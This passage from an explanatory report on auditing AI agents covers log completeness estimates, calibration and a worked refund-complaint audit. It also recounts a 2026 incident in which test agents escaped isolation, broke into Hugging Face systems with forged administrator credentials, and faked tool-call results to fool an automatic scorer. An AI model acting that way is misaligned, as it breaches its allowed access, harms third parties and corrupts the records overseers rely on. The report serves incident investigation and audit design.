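If θ = 1, the records are independent and the estimate is 44. It rises to 222 if θ = 5 and 444 if θ = 10. The three observed counts fit all three values of θ equally well. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates, explains that two lists cannot determine the total without some assumption about their dependence.

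Even if the two systems fail separately, their records can be dependent when both miss some kinds of email more often than others. Suppose both records catch 98% of 8,000 plain emails but only 60% of 2,000 emails with large attachments. Each record then contains 9,040 emails, with about 8,403 in both, and the formula gives 9,725 instead of 10,000. Estimating the two kinds separately and adding the results gives the right total. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this approach, which requires the records to be independent only among similar items.

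Its example of two lists that each cover mainly a different region shows that the estimate can also be too high. This would happen if the gateway recorded mostly one agent's emails and the framework mostly another's, because few emails would appear in both records.

A third record makes it possible to allow for some dependence between pairs of records, but this requires another assumption that nobody can test with the same data. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports simulations in which the estimates performed well when two of the three samples were independent. But *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that if the lists are dependent in a way that nothing can correct for, the data can't determine the total.

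Matching errors also have a large effect, because the number of matches is in the denominator. If the shop failed to match 1% of the 8,100 shared emails, it would estimate a total of 9,540. The increase of 95 is more than twice the 44 emails it was trying to find.

The framework's record lacks at least the 900 emails that only the gateway logged, so it covers at most 8,500/9,400, or 90.4%. The shop can be most confident of this limit because it comes from a direct count. The capture–recapture estimate is 90.0%. If the 500 script emails exist, coverage is 85.5%, but the shop would learn about them only from another source, such as an operating-system record or customers' replies.

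### Completeness in process mining

Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct how organizations work from their event logs, have studied a similar-sounding question. *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* explains that the true process behind a log is usually unknown, and treats estimating completeness as a case of estimating the number of species in a habitat. Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) also use estimators from biodiversity research in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery*. They argue that whether a log is representative depends on the question it is meant to answer.

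Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, give a small example. A log contains the activities A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. It has five kinds of activity, of which two (D and E) occur once and two (B and C) occur twice. The Chao1 estimator uses the rare kinds to estimate how many have not appeared yet:

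estimated kinds = kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 5 + 4/4 = 6.

The estimated completeness is 5/6, or 83%. The formula tends to underestimate the number of kinds, so the true completeness may be lower.

The result is about kinds of behavior, so it can't replace the coverage rate. If the shop's log lost half of its emails at random, "send email" would still be in it, and the estimated completeness would barely change. A log that captured every event could still score 83% if some rare activity had not happened yet. Imenkamp and colleagues also assume that every kind of behavior will eventually appear, which is false for an action that the software never records.

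The method is still useful for checking the shop's list of policy-relevant actions. Suppose the 10,000 runs contain 180 different sequences of actions, of which 60 occur once and 30 occur twice. The estimate is 180 + 60²/(2 × 30) = 240 sequences, so at least 60 may not have appeared yet. The shop should expect new sequences and review its list again after a few months.

### Reporting the loss by action, severity and outcome

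An average over all actions depends mostly on the most frequent ones. In the invented month, the shop's results look like this:

| Action | Source of the total | Total | In the trace | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments up to 200 euros | Payment service | 7,600 | 7,448 | 98% |
| Payments above 200 euros | Payment service | 400 | 312 | 78% |
| Blocked payment requests | Gateway's counter | 300 | 210 | 70% |
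| Emails | Capture–recapture estimate | 9,444 | 8,500 | 90% |
| Order lookups | Order system's access log | 12,000 | 11,988 | 99.9% |
| Commands inside scripts | None | Unknown | Unknown | Not measured |

Without the last row, coverage is about 96%. The shop could raise this figure by having the agent look up every order twice, because the trace captures nearly all lookups.

The overall rate for payments, 97%, is also misleading, because more than a fifth of the payments above 200 euros, which need a person's approval, are missing. The cause might be a single fault, such as a harness that closes the trace while the reviewer is still deciding. If the smaller payments average 60 euros and the larger ones 300, the missing payments total 35,520 of the 576,000 euros, so coverage by value is about 94%.

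Completeness can also vary by outcome. Suppose the shop later reversed 500 of the 8,000 payments, and the trace contains 410 (82%) of those and 98% of the rest. The trace is then least complete for the payments that customers and auditors are most likely to ask about, which also makes the calibration figures less reliable. The problem was more extreme in SWE-agent's record, where almost all the missing calls were ones SWE-agent had refused.

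The report should state how each total was obtained. The payment service's list gives a count, but the total for emails assumes that two records are independent, and the gateway's counter may share faults with its log. For commands inside scripts, the shop should write "not measured", because entering zero losses would be a guess and leaving out the row would hide the gap.

A month's rate may also be a poor guide to the next month. If three outages caused all 240 missing payments, the shop has seen three independent events, so an interval that treats the payments as 8,000 separate trials would be far too narrow. The shop could resample whole days, but with three outages that interval would still be rough. It would learn more by listing each outage's date, length and cause.

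## Using the measurements in an audit or an incident review

An audit often starts with one complaint about one action. The auditor has to find the run that produced the action, work out what happened, and decide which questions they can answer from the evidence.

### From a complaint to a finding

Suppose that on 20 April, customer 8841 writes to the shop about the refund for her coffee machine. She paid 260 euros including delivery, received only 240 back on 9 March, and suspects that no person looked at her case. The log of the agent's refund run is the detailed one described earlier, which has every required field except the approver.

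The customer doesn't know the run identifier, so the auditor asks for the transaction number on her bank statement, looks it up in the payment service's list, and finds run R-51907 in the merchant's reference. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company's complaints policy can fail in practice because the complainant has no identifier for the action. The shop can avoid this by putting a request number in every refund email. If the trace had lost this payment, as it lost 22% of payments above 200 euros, the auditor could still report that the shop had paid 240 euros and had no record of why.

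Before going further, she copies the run's entries so a scheduled deletion can't remove them, and checks them against the last outside checkpoint. She puts the seven actions in order and compares the payment with the payment service's list and the email with the customer's copy. Then she applies the rules that were in force on 9 March.

| Rule | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A refund may not exceed the price of the order | Complied | The order and the payment are both for 240 euros |
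| The email must state the amount paid | Complied | The customer's copy says 240 euros |
| After a block, the agent may not resend the same request | Complied | It asked for 260 euros, then for 240 |
| A payment above 200 euros needs approval first | Complied | The approval entry comes before the payment |
| Only trained reviewers may approve payments | Undecidable | The log does not name the approver |
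| Nobody may approve a refund on their own order | Undecidable | The log does not name the approver |

The staff rota shows that reviewer 17 was the only reviewer at work that afternoon. The auditor can mention this, but the rota doesn't show who approved the payment, so the last two findings remain undecidable.

Nian and colleagues give a finding five parts: the action, its context, the verdict on the rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Here the agent paid 240 euros after a blocked request and a retry. The shop complied with four rules, and the auditor can't decide the other two. The agent requested the payment, an unidentified person approved it, and the payment service carried it out. The entries have valid signatures and match the checkpoint. The shop can tell the customer that its rules don't cover delivery and that its log shows an approval, but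 it can't tell her who gave it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two reports from August 2026 show what investigators can establish in a much larger case. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a target program through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a store for software packages, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These test agents lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the case is weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave.

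OpenAI published its own technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by three outside researchers. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, mainly used two kinds of record:

| Record | Size | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board that agents had improvised in Artifactory | 1.2 million entries, which form about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Agents also communicated in other places |
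| Transcripts of single runs, including the model's written reasoning | About 1,300 | No times for single actions, and most lack a small part of the run |

METR found from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR also used a form of reconciliation to estimate how complete its transcripts were. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that those transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity. One reason for the difference is that part of a transcript could disappear when the agent's container (its isolated workspace) reset. The estimate is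 rough, since 91 matches in 100 would have a 95% interval from 84% to 95%. The estimate also covers only activity on the board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board could be missing.

The missing times were a smaller problem. METR reconstructed approximate times for the actions and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

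Some entries were false. Agents developed ways to fake the result of a tool call because they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such faked calls. METR found only small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed the faked results, because they were already false when they reached the log.

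OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. OpenAI's and METR's statements can both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read, but neither report establishes whether they are. An auditor should record a conflict like this as unresolved.

The agents' motives were harder to establish than their actions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also says they were trying to find solutions. METR instead concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. It based this partly on an AI model's classification of 100 agents. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check the classifications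 in detail.

Responsibility didn't follow a simple chain either. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others passed on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Nian and colleagues suggest that in such cases the auditor should reconstruct a network of interactions instead of a single chain. That network still wouldn't show which people should answer for the test, and METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response.

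METR couldn't explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also didn't know whether or how the agents had used their administrator access to Artifactory. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent used a forged administrator credential on 13 July to list users, permissions and licences, which partly answers the second question. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access.

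### Detection delay

Nian and colleagues define audit detection latency as the time between a violation and when the auditor determines that it happened. They don't count it toward whether a system is auditable, so a system with excellent records can qualify even if nobody reads them for months.

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to divide the delay into parts. Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Later warnings were more specific:

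| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in to Artifactory, found after an outage | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes; testing resumed on 7 July |
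| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Contacted Hugging Face, which recognized two of them |

The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July at 16:07 UTC, and the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July at 12:03, almost eight days later. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July because both had found the same credentials and the same outside storage account, and Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These shared identifiers linked the two companies' records, as the merchant's reference links records in the refund case.

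Neither report attributes the delay to missing logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the problem as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand how much communication between agents mattered. A more complete trace would not have helped unless someone had told them what it showed.

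Another 2026 case involved access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least ten more passed before it made the report. These dates do not show whether a record was missing or nobody had examined it.

OpenAI now uses software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The claim is plausible, but it concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied, and a future incident may look different.

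The refund shop can cheaply shorten part of its delay by reconciling payments more often. An unlogged payment waits about 15 days on average before anyone can notice it if the shop reconciles monthly, but only half a day if it reconciles daily. The shop should separately record how long staff take to investigate a mismatch and to tell the customer, because reconciling more often won't shorten either step.

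### Recovery when the logs are gone

An auditor without logs can sometimes estimate from the text itself which agent wrote each passage of a report by several agents. Implicit execution tracing, a method that Nian and colleagues describe, adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words as it writes. If somebody later copies the report into an email without the record of who wrote what, an auditor who holds the register of patterns can look for them in the text.

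In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also recovered much of the order of the agents' passages, but not which agents had communicated with each other.

Attribution accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Other methods scored at most 4.2%. The figures before and after the removal may not use exactly the same measure. Random guessing among four to six agents would get 17% to 25% of tokens right, and the other methods scored far below that, so the second measure is probably stricter. Either way, a method that is wrong more than three-quarters of the time can suggest where to look, but it can't support a finding against a particular agent.

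The company must also have switched the method on before the agents wrote the text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the auditor can't use it to check a rule or repair an altered record. In the coffee machine example, the method might indicate which agent wrote the email, but the auditor would still need the payment service's list to confirm the 240 euros. The approver's name would be lost.

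### When missing traces distort calibration

Missing traces also affect the calibration figures if the shop computes them only from runs that have a trace. Losing traces doesn't bias the figures if the losses are unrelated to whether the runs succeeded. But a crash can both make a refund fail and destroy its record, so failed runs may be more likely to be missing.

Suppose the invented month has the same outcomes as before, and 10% of the failed runs and 1% of the successful runs lose their traces, regardless of their confidence.

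| | All runs | Runs with a trace | Lost runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 9,711 | 289 |
| Decisions that stand | 7,900 | 7,821 | 79 |
| Decisions that fail | 2,100 | 1,890 | 210 |
| Success rate | 79.0% | 80.5% | 27.3% |
| Signed gap | +5.3 points | +3.8 points | +53.1 points |

The shop keeps 97.1% of its runs, but the agent's measured overconfidence is more than a quarter lower in those runs than in the full set. Mean confidence hardly changes, from 84.25% to 84.36%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the higher success rate among the kept runs.

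In general, if θ is the true success rate and m_s and m_f are the shares of successful and failed runs that lose their traces,

apparent success rate = θ(1 − m_s) / [θ(1 − m_s) + (1 − θ)(1 − m_f)].

If m_s and m_f are equal, the apparent rate is correct however many traces are missing. Sampling that favors runs with errors, as described earlier, would bias the rate the other way and make the agent look worse than it is.

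The shop can bound the effect of missing traces if it knows how many runs there were. Its web form gives an independent list of 10,000 requests, which the shop can use to find that 289 have no trace. Suppose it knows the outcomes of the others. The success rate would be 78.2% if every missing decision failed and 81.1% if every one succeeded. If the shop stores the agent's forecasts separately from the traces, it still knows the agent's mean confidence over all 10,000 runs, so the signed gap must be between about 3 and 6 points.

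The shop can do better by looking up what happened to the missing requests, since the payment service lists a reversed payment even if the trace is missing. A random sample of 50 of the 289 missing requests would contain about 36 failures, compared with about ten in 50 runs with traces. For the same reason, the shop should draw the monthly audit sample from the list of requests, so that it can include runs without a trace.

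### A one-page report

Calibration and completeness therefore belong in the same report. This is how the shop might present the invented month of March, when every request had at least a partial trace:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval or limit | Denominator and its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with some trace | 100% | Full count | 10,000 requests, from the web form |
| Success rate | 79.0% | 76.7% to 81.3% | All 10,000 runs, estimated from 1,900 labels |
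| Signed gap | +5.3 points | +3.0 to +7.5 | The same runs |
| Success rate at 0.95 confidence | 86% | 83% to 89% | 5,000 runs, estimated from 500 labels |
| Bad decisions that reached the reviewer | 19% | 17% to 21% | About 2,100 bad decisions, estimated from the labels |
| Payments up to 200 euros in the trace | 98% | Full count | 7,600, from the payment service |
| Payments above 200 euros in the trace | 78% | Full count | 400, from the payment service |
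| Blocked requests in the trace | 70% | The counter may share faults with the log | 300, from the gateway's counter |
| Emails in the trace | 90% | At most 90.4% | About 9,444, estimated from two incomplete records |
| Commands inside scripts | Not measured | None | No independent source |
| Rules an auditor can decide | 4 of 6 | Does not apply | The shop's list of rules |

Below the table, the shop should list what it excluded, which in this example is 300 seeded test refunds and 85 requests that customers withdrew before the agent acted. It should also give the agent's version, the date of the completeness check, and the outcome rule with its 30-day deadline.

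Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for agent systems, a short document modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to describe machine-learning models. The card's sixth question is what happens when logs are missing, redacted or separated from the work they describe. The shop could answer that it can recover payment amounts from the payment service but has no second record of approvals. The card describes how the system is built, so the shop would need to revise it when the system changes, whereas the figures in the table need updating every month.

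### Who should verify the figures

The team that runs the agent should not be the only one to check the report, because that team benefits from good figures. A small shop can ask someone from its accounts department to get the payment list directly from the payment service, redraw the sample and repeat the calculations. An outside auditor makes more sense when mistakes could harm people who have no dealings with the company, or when customers have reason to distrust it.

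An outsider still depends on what the company provides. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR says this substantially changed its understanding of the incident. An auditor who receives only some of the runs should ask how the company chose them and compare them with a full list.

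METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because no one could read all the transcripts in six days. The analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR acknowledges that the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could have misled the researchers without their noticing. As with AI judges, an auditor should where possible use a different model from the one under review, and people should check a random sample of the model's conclusions.

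METR's report is more useful because it discloses these limits, but the investigation did not fully check OpenAI's account. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to examine how training produced such behavior and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It says this would need deep access and could take weeks or months, while a narrower review could establish the basic facts sooner.

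### Whether ordinary observability is enough

Many companies already practice observability, which means collecting logs, traces and measurements so that developers can see what their software is doing. They may reasonably ask why audits need anything more. The Hugging Face case partly supports them, because investigators rebuilt the main events of a complicated attack largely from test transcripts and the contents of a package store, neither of which is an audit log. Extra logging also costs money and collects more personal data. For a complaint about the size of a refund, an auditor may need only a debugging trace and the payment service's list.

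Permission was easy to judge in the Hugging Face case because attacking another company was plainly outside the agents' task. In ordinary business, permission is often disputed. For example, a refund of 240 euros is fine with the right approval and a violation without it, but the payment looks the same either way. Nian and colleagues also cite a survey of 17 observability tools, which warns that links between steps may have been missed.

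Shi and DiFranzo make the broader objection that observability can become a substitute for accountability if it leaves users to check an agent's work after they can no longer intervene. They follow each action through seven stages, and a perfect trace covers only one of them: permission, the action, the trace, a point where someone can stop the action, a check of the result, recovery, and a way to challenge it. For instance, if the shop asks for approval after the money has gone, the trace will accurately record an approval that came too late. Adding more approvals does not always help, because people who face constant requests may start to accept them without looking.

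The argument is strongest for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone other than the user, and weak for routine lookups. A company can test whether its current records are enough by asking someone outside the agent's team to use them to settle 20 past complaints, including some about permission. If most of the complaints can't be settled because the same field is missing, the company should start recording that field before it buys another monitoring tool.
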